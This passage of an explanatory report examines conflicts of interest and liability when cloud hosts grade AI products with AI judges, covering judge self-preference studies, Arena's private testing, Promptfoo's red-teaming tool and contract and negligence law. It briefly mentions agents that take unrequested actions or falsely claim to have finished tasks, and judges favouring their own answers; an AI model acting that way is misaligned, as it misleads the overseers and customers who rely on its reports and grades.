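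The two studies are compatible, because both found large differences between models and the 10.4% is an average over many judges with no self-preference and some with a lot. The subtraction may also explain a disagreement about how self-preference changes with model size. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports less self-preference in larger models. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, in the Qwen 2.5 family, judges did pick their own inferior answers less often as size increased, from about 50% of the time for the smallest model to 22% for the 32B version. After the subtraction, the rate instead rose with size, from about zero to 12 points. Larger models made fewer mistakes overall, but more of their remaining mistakes favoured their own answers.

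It's uncertain how far this applies to safety grades. Both studies asked judges to choose between two answers, whereas a safety grader usually labels one answer at a time. Yang and colleagues also couldn't separate a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for related models' answers, which matters more to a host that sells a family of models. Their definition of equal quality depends on two AI judges, although human experts agreed with it on about 80% of deliberately difficult pairs.

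### Biased models and commercial interests

Self-preference is a statistical tendency in a model, whereas a commercial interest is a reason for people to want a certain result. Either can exist without the other. LongCat would favour its own answers just as much if a charity ran it, and Amazon would gain from good grades for its Nova models even if its judges had no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down, even though higher grades would help Anthropic sell it.

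A judge's bias and commercial interests need different checks. Anyone with access to a judge can measure its bias by giving it comparable answers from different models. Commercial interests affect people's decisions, such as which judges to offer, how to word a template, when to replace a model and which weaknesses to publish. Testing the judge may reveal the effects of those decisions, but not the reasons for them.

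The problems can also combine. For example, a host might find that one of its judges is lenient towards the host's own models and keep using it for that reason.

### Customers that pay for their own tests

The software firm in the fictional case paid for the test, wrote the prompts, chose the judge and needed a pass to make the sale. Credit ratings have a similar conflict. A company or bank that issues bonds pays an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's to rate the risk of default, and investors rely on the rating. Until around 1970, investors paid for the ratings through subscriptions.

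Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top rating, AAA, to many securities backed by American home loans. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given it to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of that year's AAA mortgage securities were later downgraded. Banks could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous one, a practice known as *ratings shopping*. The agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, so payment was not the only cause of the inflated ratings. An Australian court later held Standard & Poor's liable to investors over a AAA rating from the same period.

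A software firm can shop for judges much as a bond issuer shops for ratings, and far more cheaply. Sunkavalli's judges differed so much on the same essays that a firm that tried several might well find one that passed its product. The firm also has more control than a bond issuer, because it writes the test questions.

The host is probably under less pressure to inflate grades than credit rating agencies were. A few large banks brought the agencies a lot of business and could take it elsewhere. A host with thousands of customers has little to lose if one of them fails a test, and it may not even know what score the customer needs. Most of the pressure falls on the customer's own employees, who choose the settings and know what the sale is worth.

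### Hosts that earn more when products launch

A host charges for grading, but it can earn much more from running the product afterwards. If the hospital assistant answered 2,000 questions a day on the host's cloud, the 1,000-answer test would equal half a day's use. The host could therefore lose years of revenue by giving the assistant a failing grade.

This incentive is weaker than it looks because the host can also profit from a fail. A customer whose product fails may buy a guardrail, use a more expensive model or pay for more tests. Some customers run their products elsewhere and upload only the answers for grading. A host would also lose business if people stopped trusting its grades.

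The conflict is more likely to affect decisions about the whole service than any single grade. A product team that has to increase cloud use might choose a lenient default threshold because a strict one would discourage customers. It might also put off replacing a judge that misses too much. Each choice could have an innocent explanation. The self-preference studies would not detect a judge that was equally lenient towards everyone.

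### OpenAI and Promptfoo

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024 to help developers test AI applications. Its open-source software runs ordinary evaluations and simulated attacks, such as attempts to make a chatbot leak private data or ignore its instructions. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo said that more than 350,000 developers had used the software and that teams at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on it. The company had 23 employees.

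On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into OpenAI Frontier, its platform for companies to create and run "AI coworkers". The planned features include automated security tests, as well as reports that help customers document their testing and meet compliance requirements. OpenAI would therefore supply both the system and the evidence that the system is safe. Promptfoo's founders said that it would stay open source and keep supporting models from many companies.

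So far they appear to have kept that promise. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison last updated on November 9, describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI and lists an October 25 release under the permissive MIT licence. The free edition allows up to 10,000 probes a month.

There is no sign that OpenAI has changed the tests to favour its own models, but it now has the opportunity. It could be slow to add an attack that works well against its models, or quick to add one that works against a competitor's. It could do either without making a false statement or writing suspicious code. Users can see which attacks the public code contains, but they need expertise to notice that one is missing.

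The owner of a testing tool can also close it down. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, reports that OpenAI scheduled the end of Evals, its hosted testing service, for November 30, 2026. A company may have good business reasons to retire a service, but customers who need to repeat an old test might no longer be able to. Promptfoo's licence gives its users some protection, since anyone can copy the existing code and continue developing it.

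### Arena and the developers it ranks

Arena is a useful case because it sells evaluations to some of the companies whose models it ranks. Most of its rankings measure people's preferences rather than safety, and people do most of the judging. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent.

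In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena's ranking using data on about two million votes and 243 models. They found that Arena let some developers test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they identified no private versions from academic labs, 10 from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4.

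Picking the best of several scores exaggerates quality even when all the versions are equally good, because each score includes luck. If 27 identical models each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

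Singh and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received less than 30%. Developers can train on this data, and in one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts.

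Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes AI models and competes in the ranking. They disclosed this and said their experience submitting models had prompted the study.

Arena rejected much of the criticism. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It estimated the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this benefit shrank to nothing as new votes came in. Arena also pointed out that the two identical models' scores were within each other's margin of error, and that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions.

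Arena had a good point about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues gave two inconsistent estimates from simulations, about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from twenty. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply that matches Arena's argument, explains that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. But the overlapping margins of error don't answer the complaint, because luck alone moved one copy of a model past four others, and a developer with many private tests can exploit that luck.

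New votes remove the part of a score that came from luck, provided that the public gets the version Arena tested. The public got a different version of Llama 4. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the public version to the site.

All of this happened before Arena launched its first paid product in September 2025. The company, then called LMArena, promised to evaluate every public model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualised revenue from paid evaluations had reached $100 million by June 2026. In October Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).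 The investment research firm Sacra says customers pay according to the number of votes, prompts and comparisons they use. Arena therefore earns more when developers test more, but one of Singh and colleagues' main recommendations was to limit private testing.

The current rules address only some of the criticism. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows a developer to test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before the test is complete. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score permanently. But if Arena tested a model anonymously before its release, it now marks the model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. This is stricter than Arena's original promise in 2025, which applied only when a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. A developer that wants a model ranked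 shortly before its public release must also confirm in writing that the ranked and released models are identical.

Arena has since moved closer to safety grading. 凤凰网's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a new alignment ranking that checks whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Arena said when announcing the ranking that the world needed a neutral third party and that it was beginning to fill that role. Nothing published so far shows that paying customers get better scores. But Arena earns its revenue from the developers it ranks, so its own word isn't enough to establish that it is neutral.

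### Can outsiders check the results?

Hosts and testing companies can reply that outsiders don't need to trust them. AWS publishes its judge templates, Promptfoo publishes its code, and customers can have judges from several suppliers grade the same answers. If a grade looks wrong, someone can repeat the test.

This is a serious argument. A hospital that had the software firm's 1,000 prompts and answers could cheaply regrade them all on Bedrock with a different judge. Openness also helped Singh and colleagues, who based much of their audit on data that Arena had released. Arena now publishes its ranking software and a log of changes to its methods. *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in October 2026 Arena began using an AI judge to decide whether an agent's failed computer command was the agent's own mistake. Without the log, outsiders might never have known that a judge model had become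 part of the score.

The argument has three weaknesses, though. The first is that the hospital can't regrade answers that it has never seen.

Open methods also reveal little about unpublished results. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private versions but could not see their final scores. Similarly, a hosted grader's open methods would reveal little about test runs that a customer leaves out of its report.

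A choice of judges lets a buyer get a second opinion, but it also makes it easier for a seller to find a judge that will give a pass. The choice is a safeguard only if the buyer makes it, or if both sides agree on a judge before the test.

### Remedies

If the software firm's assistant runs on Claude, the hospital could insist on a judge from a different supplier. This removes direct self-preference, but the grade could rise or fall. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers more harshly than other models' answers, so a different judge might give a product based on that model a higher grade.

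Bias can also pass from one model to another through training. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for two rival testing companies that also sold training data. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set. GPT-4o then chose the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude chose that model 39.1% of the time. The buyer therefore needs to know which models helped train the product, as well as which one it runs on.

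A better prompt can help when no suitable alternative exists. Yang and colleagues had four biased judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take a majority vote. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, so most of it remained.

Changing the judge does not remove the host's commercial interests. Amazon hosts both its own models and Claude, and it is a major investor in Anthropic, Claude's developer. A judge from another company may therefore still have financial ties to the host.

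**Disclosure of financial ties.** The same ICLR blog post proposes a "Financial Incentive Statement" in which testers declare their business relationships with the developers they grade. For a hosted grade, the statement could name the judge's owner, its operator and the company that paid for the test, and list any investments between them. It would take almost no work to produce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for outside organisations that assess its systems from within.

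Disclosure alone has a poor record. Investors before 2008 generally knew that issuers paid for ratings, and many relied on them anyway. A hospital that learns the judge and the product come from connected companies still can't tell whether to treat a reported 1.2% as 1.5% or 5%. Disclosure becomes useful if the contract attaches a consequence to it, such as a larger human check whenever the companies are connected.

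After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tried to limit conflicts of interest at credit rating agencies. In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) barred agencies from rating a product if they had advised the issuer on how to structure it to get the desired rating. It also barred analysts from taking part in fee negotiations. In 2014 it barred staff involved in sales and marketing from working on ratings. The European Union banned agencies from consulting for the companies they rate.

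Cloud companies could not follow these rules exactly, because hosting is their main business and grading is a side service. A complete ban would end hosted grading. A narrower version seems practical, in which the staff who select and update judges would not report to the sales team, and the host would not help a customer pass a particular test that it also grades. General advice on making a product safer should remain allowed, since testing is meant to find problems and fix them. Standards for testing bodies already contain independence requirements that a host could adapt.

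The hospital, rather than the graded firm, could order and pay for the test. It would then choose the prompts and the judge, receive every answer, and know how many times the test had run. This would resolve most of the customer's conflict of interest, but not the host's.

Investors once paid for credit ratings, and one common explanation for why issuers now pay instead is that photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings. Hospitals could face the same problem, since each would rather wait for another to test the product. But a bond rating took analysts weeks, whereas a hosted test of 1,000 answers is cheap and the human check described earlier is quick. Writing good medical test prompts would probably cost more than running them, but hospitals could share that expense.

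Whoever pays for the grading might want the assistant to pass. A hospital manager who has already promised savings from the assistant, for example, may not welcome a bad result. An insurer that would have to compensate injured patients has a stronger interest in finding problems before anyone is hurt.

A neutral body could also assign the tester. In 2010 the US Congress told the SEC to study a system in which a board would choose the rating agency for each complex security. The SEC reported in 2012 but never adopted the system, and issuers still pay for most ratings. A group of hospitals could try a smaller version without waiting for legislation by keeping a private set of prompts and drawing the judge at random from an agreed list after the seller has submitted its product.

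## How the service contract divides the loss

If a false grade gets past these safeguards, the software firm in the fictional case will probably turn first to its contract with the host. The firm accepted that contract by ticking a box or starting to use the service. The standard terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google all leave most of the loss with the customer.

### Amazon's standard terms

The two most important documents are the Customer Agreement, which AWS (2026) last revised on June 1, and the Service Terms, where AWS (2026) adds rules for its AI products. Together, their clauses form an argument that the customer should be responsible for a grade.

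Under the Service Terms, whatever a customer generates with Amazon's AI services is the customer's content, and the Customer Agreement makes customers responsible for their content. The grade therefore belongs to the software firm. AWS (2025) is more direct in its Responsible AI Policy, which makes customers and their users responsible for "all decisions made, advice given, actions taken" on the basis of its AI services.

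Ownership alone is weak evidence of who is liable. A factory that orders a laboratory test owns the report, but that doesn't make it responsible for the laboratory's mistakes. The clauses that follow do more to determine who bears the loss.

AWS supplies its services "as is" and does not promise that they will be free of errors or fit for a particular purpose. AWS therefore breaks no promise about accuracy if a judge misses most harmful answers. The agreement also replaces any earlier representations, so the firm would struggle to rely on a sales page.

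Even if the firm can show that AWS did something wrong, it cannot recover lost profits, revenue, customers or goodwill, or any indirect loss. For other losses, AWS will pay at most what the firm paid for "the Services that gave rise to the liability" in the 12 months before the liability arose.

This cap protects both sides, but it does not apply to *indemnities*, which are promises to cover another party's losses. AWS's indemnity in the Customer Agreement covers only intellectual property claims. The customer's is much wider, covering AWS's losses from any third-party claim over the customer's use of the service. If the hospital sued AWS over the grade, AWS could recover its losses, including legal fees, from the firm.

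The customer also may not imply that AWS endorses its business. The firm could presumably tell the hospital that a judge on Bedrock had graded the assistant, but not that Amazon vouched for the grade. AWS sets conditions on publishing tests of its services, though these affect the disclosure of weaknesses more than the division of loss.

AWS allows customers to use its AI services to support healthcare, but its Service Terms state that the services are not meant for clinical use by themselves and leave any resulting liability with the customer. Its Responsible AI Policy also requires human oversight and testing when customers use AI for consequential decisions, including medical advice. If the firm had relied on the judge alone for a medical product, AWS might reply that the firm had broken the contract.

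The firm has even less protection if another company supplied the judge. AWS classes Claude and other outside models on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content", which it excludes from its definition of a service. It makes no promises about that content, and the supplier's own terms apply too.

### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft divides its terms between a Customer Agreement and Product Terms. Google puts its liability rules in the Google Cloud Terms of Service. According to its change log (Google Cloud, 2026), Google revised the clause on the amount of liability in October 2025, when it brought its Workspace office software under the same terms.

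| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose content is the output? | The customer's | The customer's | The customer's |
| Promise that grades are accurate | None | None | None |
| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cap on the host's liability | 12 months' fees for the services that gave rise to the liability | 12 months' fees for the product | 12 months' fees for the services concerned |
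| Outsiders' claims that the customer must cover | Any claim over the customer's use | Claims that the customer's use broke the law or harmed someone, and claims from high-risk use | Claims over the customer's own applications and data, or over prohibited use |
| Copyright claims over output | Host defends the customer if the service is on a list | Host defends the customer if the product is covered | Host defends the customer if the service is on a list |

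For online services, Microsoft warrants only that it will meet the service-level agreement, which mainly concerns uptime. A grader could meet those uptime terms and still be wrong about every dose. The warranty also excludes previews, such as the Safety Rubric Evaluators.

The three hosts differ most in what the customer must cover. Google's clause is the narrowest, while Microsoft's Product Terms require the most when people could get hurt. They define *high-risk use* as any use in which a failure of the service could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. The customer must cover Microsoft's losses from claims over such a use, without a cap, even if the claim is that Microsoft was negligent. An assistant that answers questions about doses could well qualify. Grading that assistant is less clearly a high-risk use, since the test takes place before any patient is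 involved, but a failure in the test could still lead to an injury.

Microsoft's terms also vary by country. In the UK text of its Customer Agreement, Microsoft lifts the limits on its liability for wilful misconduct and *gross negligence*, meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. A US text from June 2024, posted by the reseller BEMO (2024), has no such exception. Under those two texts, a British firm and an American firm could have very different rights after the same tampering with the same grader.

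### The copyright promise

AWS accepts much more risk when the complaint is about copyright. If someone claims that the output of a listed AI service infringes their intellectual property, AWS will defend the customer and pay any final judgment or settlement, without a cap. The list includes Amazon's Nova models, but not Claude or other suppliers' models on Bedrock. With Nova Pro as its judge, the firm would have had unlimited cover if the judge's short explanation copied someone's text, but almost none for a wrong verdict.

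Customers lose AWS's promise if they fail to switch on the available filters, or if they use output that they should know may infringe someone's rights. AWS also controls the legal defence. Microsoft sets similar conditions. Google Cloud's published list names several of Google's own models but none from outside suppliers.

AWS has kept extending its list of covered services. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the addition of AWS DevOps Agent and AWS Security Agent in August. Security Agent looks for weaknesses in customers' software, much as a safety grader looks for harmful answers. AWS now covers copyright claims over what Security Agent writes, but not the cost of a weakness it misses.

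Hosts sometimes accept open-ended risks, such as copyright claims. A host chooses the training data for its own models and can filter out copied text, so it has considerable control over whether a claim arises. Buyers were also worried about such claims, and promising to cover them made the products easier to sell.

A host could cover part of the grading risk on the same basis, because it controls the judge and the staff who can alter it. But it doesn't control the customer's prompts or the hospital's decision to rely on the result. Covering every loss from a wrong grade would be a much bigger commitment than the copyright promise.

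### A $4 million loss

Suppose the firm in the fictional case used Bedrock. In the year before the false grade was discovered, it paid AWS $30,000 for the whole AI platform, including $600 for grading. The false grade costs the firm $4 million. The firm pays the hospital $3 million to cover the replacement assistant and the patient's claim, and loses $1 million in profit when other hospitals cancel their orders.

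The firm must first show that AWS broke the contract or some other legal duty. If the judge was merely inaccurate, the claim probably fails. If the firm does show a breach, the exclusion of lost profits removes $1 million from the claim. AWS would also argue that the other $3 million is indirect, because it arose from the firm's separate deal with the hospital. Even if the firm wins that argument, the cap still applies.

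| | If "the service" is all of Bedrock | If "the service" is grading alone |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Loss after removing lost profits | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Most that AWS would pay | $30,000 | $600 |
| Loss left with the firm | $3,970,000 | $3,999,400 |
| Share of the loss recovered | 0.75% | 0.015% |

The firm has the better argument about what counts as the service. AWS defines a service as each of the services it makes available, including those described in the Service Terms. The Service Terms list Amazon Bedrock as a single AI service and do not list its testing tool separately. AWS could reply that only the grading "gave rise to" the liability. If the grading model was Claude, AWS could also argue that the fees for Claude paid for third-party content rather than a service, which might bring the cap below $600.

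The date the liability arose also matters, because the firm tested the assistant before selling it and probably ran up most of its Bedrock bill later, once patients were using it. If the liability arose on the day of the false grade, most of the $30,000 would not count. Microsoft counts back from the most recent incident behind the claim, which could help a customer whose bill had grown since the test.

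Under either reading, the firm bears more than 99% of the loss, so it would do better to try to remove the cap than to argue about its size.

### The hospital's position

The cap does not bind the hospital, because the hospital has no contract with AWS over the grade and a contract generally can't limit the rights of outsiders. If the hospital has a negligence claim against AWS, it can seek its full loss. But the contract doesn't help it establish that claim, because AWS states that the agreement gives outsiders no rights.

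Many hospitals have an AWS account for other purposes, such as storing records. The agreement for that account would exclude indirect losses and lost profits "under any cause of action". AWS might also try to apply the cap, pointing out that the hospital had paid nothing for the grader. The hospital could answer that the cap covers only liability "under this Agreement", and that the grade came from someone else's account.

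If the hospital sued AWS and won $3 million, AWS could use the indemnity to claim that sum and its legal fees from the firm. AWS would bear the loss itself only if the firm could not pay or the law blocked the indemnity. A small software firm might well be unable to pay $3 million, which matters to the hospital when it decides whom to sue.

The hospital's simplest claim is against the firm, which promised that fewer than 2% of answers would be harmful. But the hospital agreed to accept a hosted judge's grade as proof that the firm had kept this promise. The firm could argue that the passing grade settled the question, and the hospital could reply that it had agreed to accept only a grade that nobody had manipulated. A better contract would set a limit on the product's true rate of harmful answers and treat the grade as evidence that either side could challenge.

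### When courts set limits aside

Courts usually hold businesses to the liability limits they accept. Washington State law governs AWS's contracts with US customers, and the state's Supreme Court enforced such a limit in *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000). A fault in Timberline's software had caused a builder to bid $1.95 million too little for a project at a Seattle hospital. Timberline had known about the fault for months, but the court still upheld a clause that limited damages to the licence fee. Most AWS disputes in the US would go to an arbitrator, who must also follow the agreement's terms.

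**United States.** Serious misconduct can defeat a contractual limit on damages. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a dispatcher at a fire alarm monitoring company ignored signals from a burning Manhattan skyscraper after misunderstanding whether the alarm system was in service. New York's highest court ruled that a clause limiting damages to a nominal sum gives no protection against gross negligence, and left a trial to determine whether the dispatcher had been grossly negligent. The case resembles hosted grading in that a cheap monitoring service failed and caused an enormous loss. However, a New York ruling would not bind a court or arbitrator applying Washington law.

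In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many limits on liability in a company's standard terms to be reasonable. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), faulty software overstated a council's population, so the council set its local tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The supplier's terms capped its liability at £100,000, but the courts found the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier had large resources and £50 million of insurance. A customer could make the same argument about Amazon's resources, but English courts are more willing to uphold limits between experienced businesses. AWS's British customers also can't count on the English test, because they contract with its Luxembourg company under Luxembourg law.

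In the French *Chronopost* case (1996), a courier promised to deliver a company's bid by noon the next day and delivered it late. Its terms limited compensation to the price of the delivery. The Cour de cassation refused to apply the limit because it contradicted the courier's essential obligation, and the French Civil Code now contains a similar rule. A grading customer could argue that a refund is just as inadequate a remedy for a false grade. This argument is harder to make because Chronopost had promised a delivery time, whereas hosts promise nothing about accuracy. In 2010, the same court upheld a liability cap in a software dispute between Faurecia and Oracle, who had negotiated the price and the cap together.

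For some customers, the contract itself removes the cap, so no court has to. For accounts in the European Union, AWS lifts all its liability limits for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, and the customer need not cover AWS for losses caused by such conduct. British accounts do not get this exception. Under Microsoft's Austrian terms, ordinary law governs its liability for intentional acts and for maliciously hiding a defect.

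The result therefore depends heavily on who manipulated the grade. If an employee of the software firm did it, the host has done nothing wrong and the firm bears the loss. If someone at the host did it deliberately, an EU customer could seek the whole $4 million, including the lost profits. The host might reply that an employee who acted alone did not act on its behalf. An American customer would have to persuade an arbitrator to set the cap aside. If nobody manipulated anything and the AI grader was just poor, the cap would probably hold in all of these places.

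### What a customer can negotiate

Under the standard agreement, AWS rejects any terms that a customer adds to an order, and it can change the agreement by posting a new version online. A large hospital group or a government buyer might get better terms, but a firm that spends $600 on grading has little chance of doing so.

AWS promises 12 months' notice before it withdraws an important function, but makes no such promise about changes to how a judge behaves. Microsoft reserves the right to make commercially reasonable changes to its services. A customer could ask for 30 days' notice of any new judge version or instructions, with access to the old and new versions during that time to compare them on a fixed set of answers.

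A Bedrock customer receives the full report of its own test, but would need the host's records to show who changed the judge and when. The contract could require the host to keep those records for several years and release them in a dispute. The customer should also store its own copies elsewhere, because AWS promises to keep a customer's content for only 30 days after most account closures.

The host could promise a limit on the judge's errors, for example a sensitivity of at least 0.90 and a specificity of at least 0.98 on a set of medical answers labelled by people. The manipulated judge described earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.30, would break that promise. The customer would then have to prove only that the judge fell short, rather than prove negligence or intent. The set would need to be large, and the host should not see it in advance. Hosts would probably resist promising this about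 another company's model.

The customer should ask for a higher cap. Law Insider, a database of contracts, lists seven Microsoft enterprise contracts that cap liability at 12 months' fees and two that cap it at 24 times the monthly fee, so caps can evidently vary. But doubling the firm's $30,000 cap would still cover only 1.5% of its loss. A fixed sum, such as $1 million, would cover far more than a multiple of a small bill. The customer should also ask the host to remove the cap for deliberate manipulation and gross negligence, and to drop the indemnity in those cases.

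The last of these requests is probably the most valuable and the easiest to justify, because AWS and Microsoft already accept something similar in Europe. Better records would come next, since an exception for misconduct is of little use to a customer who can't prove misconduct.

### Is the cap fair?

Hosts have a good argument that covering losses like this one would force them to raise prices. The firm paid $600 for grading and lost $4 million. If about one in 6,700 customers paying the same fee had a claim of that size, the payouts would use up everything those customers paid for grading. Through higher prices, a company testing a recipe chatbot would help pay for the risks of a medical one.

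Hosts also have little control over how people use their grades. AWS did not write the firm's prompts and had no say in the 2% limit. It may not have known that a hospital was involved. The firm knew all of this and could have bought insurance or hired clinicians to read a sample of the answers. If the host covered every loss, customers would have less reason to do either.

These reasons for limiting liability are strong for ordinary errors, but much weaker when someone at the host tampers with the judge, or when the host knows that the judge misses dangerous doses and hides this. The host controls its own staff and records, and the customer can't protect itself against a fault it can't see. A low price may justify an imperfect test, but customers who pay $600 still expect the host to run it honestly.

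A host could also offer two versions of the service. The basic one would keep the present liability cap, while a more expensive one would come with a stated error rate and a cap of perhaps $1 million, backed by insurance. The insurer would want to know how often the grader was wrong before setting a premium, and might insist on independent tests. If no insurer would cover a grader at a reasonable price, hospitals would have good reason to doubt its grades.

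## Liability for negligence and misleading statements

The host's liability cap doesn't bind the hospital or the patient in the fictional case. But without a contract to sue on, they would have to rely on *tort* (the law on harm caused outside a contract), mainly negligence.

How tort law applies to AI testers is unsettled. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a US government report, raises the question of whether AI auditors should be liable to the public, as well as to their clients, for faulty audits. It leaves the answer to courts, agencies and legislatures. For now, lawyers would have to argue from older cases about auditors, rating agencies and product testers.

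To recover from the host for negligence, a relying party has to establish five things:

1. The host owed it a duty of care.
2. The host fell short of that duty.
3. It was reasonable to rely on the grade.
4. If someone else manipulated the grade, the host's carelessness still caused the loss.
5. The law allows people to recover that kind of loss.

Suppose the software firm has gone bankrupt without covering the hospital's $3 million loss. The loss consists of $400,000 in compensation that the hospital paid the patient and $2.6 million for withdrawing and replacing the assistant.

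### A duty to people who get hurt

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 324A covers a company that provides a service to one party and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect someone else. The company is liable for physical harm that its carelessness causes that person if the carelessness increased the risk, if the company had taken over a duty that its client owed to the person, or if the harm happened because the client or the injured person relied on the service.

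The patient may still have a claim despite never having heard of the grader. If the firm honestly relied on the grader to catch dangerous answers before the launch, the patient could use that reliance to support the claim.

The closest American precedent is *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969). A woman was badly hurt when she slipped on her kitchen floor in new shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a Hearst magazine. She said she had bought the shoes because of the seal, and alleged that Hearst had either not tested them or had tested them carelessly. The California Court of Appeal ruled that Hearst could be liable if this was true. Advertisers paid Hearst for the seal because it persuaded people to buy, so Hearst owed those people ordinary care even without a contract.

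Hearst raised two defences that a host might also try. The first was that it had promised only a refund or a replacement under its seal, but the court said that this promise did not limit liability for an injury. The second was that calling the shoes "good ones" was merely an opinion. The court replied that a company that presents itself as a disinterested expert can be liable for a careless opinion. A host would therefore struggle to defend a badge by saying that a judge model's verdict is only an opinion.

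The court in *Hanberry* decided only that the case could go ahead, not that Hearst had been careless. It also refused to make Hearst liable regardless of fault, because Hearst had at most tested samples and could not be held responsible for one badly made pair of shoes.

Later California decisions kept the rule narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the court refused to apply it to a magazine that had merely carried an advertisement. *Yanase v. Automobile Club of So. Cal.* (1989) involved a man who was shot dead at a motel listed in an automobile club's guidebook. The claim against the club failed because its rating of the motel included no statement about the neighbourhood's safety.

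*Yanase* would help a host, because a pass on Microsoft's four main safety evaluators is not a statement about medicine doses. The patient would have a better argument if the AI judge had used AWS's broader harmfulness template.

### A duty to people who lose money

The hospital's $2.6 million is a *pure economic loss*, a financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts are more reluctant to compensate these losses because one false statement can reach any number of people.

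The classic case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in New York. Touche, an accounting firm, certified the accounts of a rubber importer and supplied 32 copies. The accounts showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the importer was insolvent and its managers had falsified the books. Ultramares lent the importer money, relying on the accounts. Touche knew that the importer would show the accounts to lenders, but not that Ultramares would be among those lenders. The court rejected the negligence claim, warning of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

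Section 552 of the *Restatement* is less strict. It applies to anyone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business to guide other people's business decisions. People who rely on the information can recover financial losses only if they belong to a limited group that the supplier meant to inform or knew its client would inform. The loss must also come from the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind. The hospital might qualify if the firm had told the host it needed the grade to sell to a few hospitals, but would be much less likely to qualify if the host knew only that customers sometimes share their results.

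The leading English case, *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), also depended on the purpose of the statement. Caparo bought shares in a company and then took it over, relying on audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million, when Caparo said the company had actually made a loss. The House of Lords ruled that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because the purpose of the legally required audit was to help shareholders supervise the company, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. Under *Caparo*, a claimant generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, that the parties had a close enough relationship, and that imposing a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. A host could argue that it supplied the grade to help the firm improve its product, not to help a hospital decide whether to buy it.

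The Australian case against the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P), mentioned earlier, had the opposite outcome. In 2006 the bank ABN Amro invented a bond-like product that was a heavily leveraged bet on the cost of insuring companies' debts. It hired S&P to rate the product. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012), the product could get a AAA rating only if it defaulted in fewer than 0.728% of simulations. The bank had hired two former S&P employees and had a good idea of how S&P would run the test.

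The bank worked out which inputs would produce a AAA rating and pressed S&P to use them. It told S&P in writing five times that the market's average volatility had been 15%, when it had been about 28%. S&P could easily have calculated the figure but didn't, and the notes would not have been rated AAA without the error. At least one person at S&P thought that the bank had, intentionally or not, "gamed" the model. Thirteen local councils bought about A$16 million of the notes through LGFS, a financial firm, and got back less than a tenth of their money.

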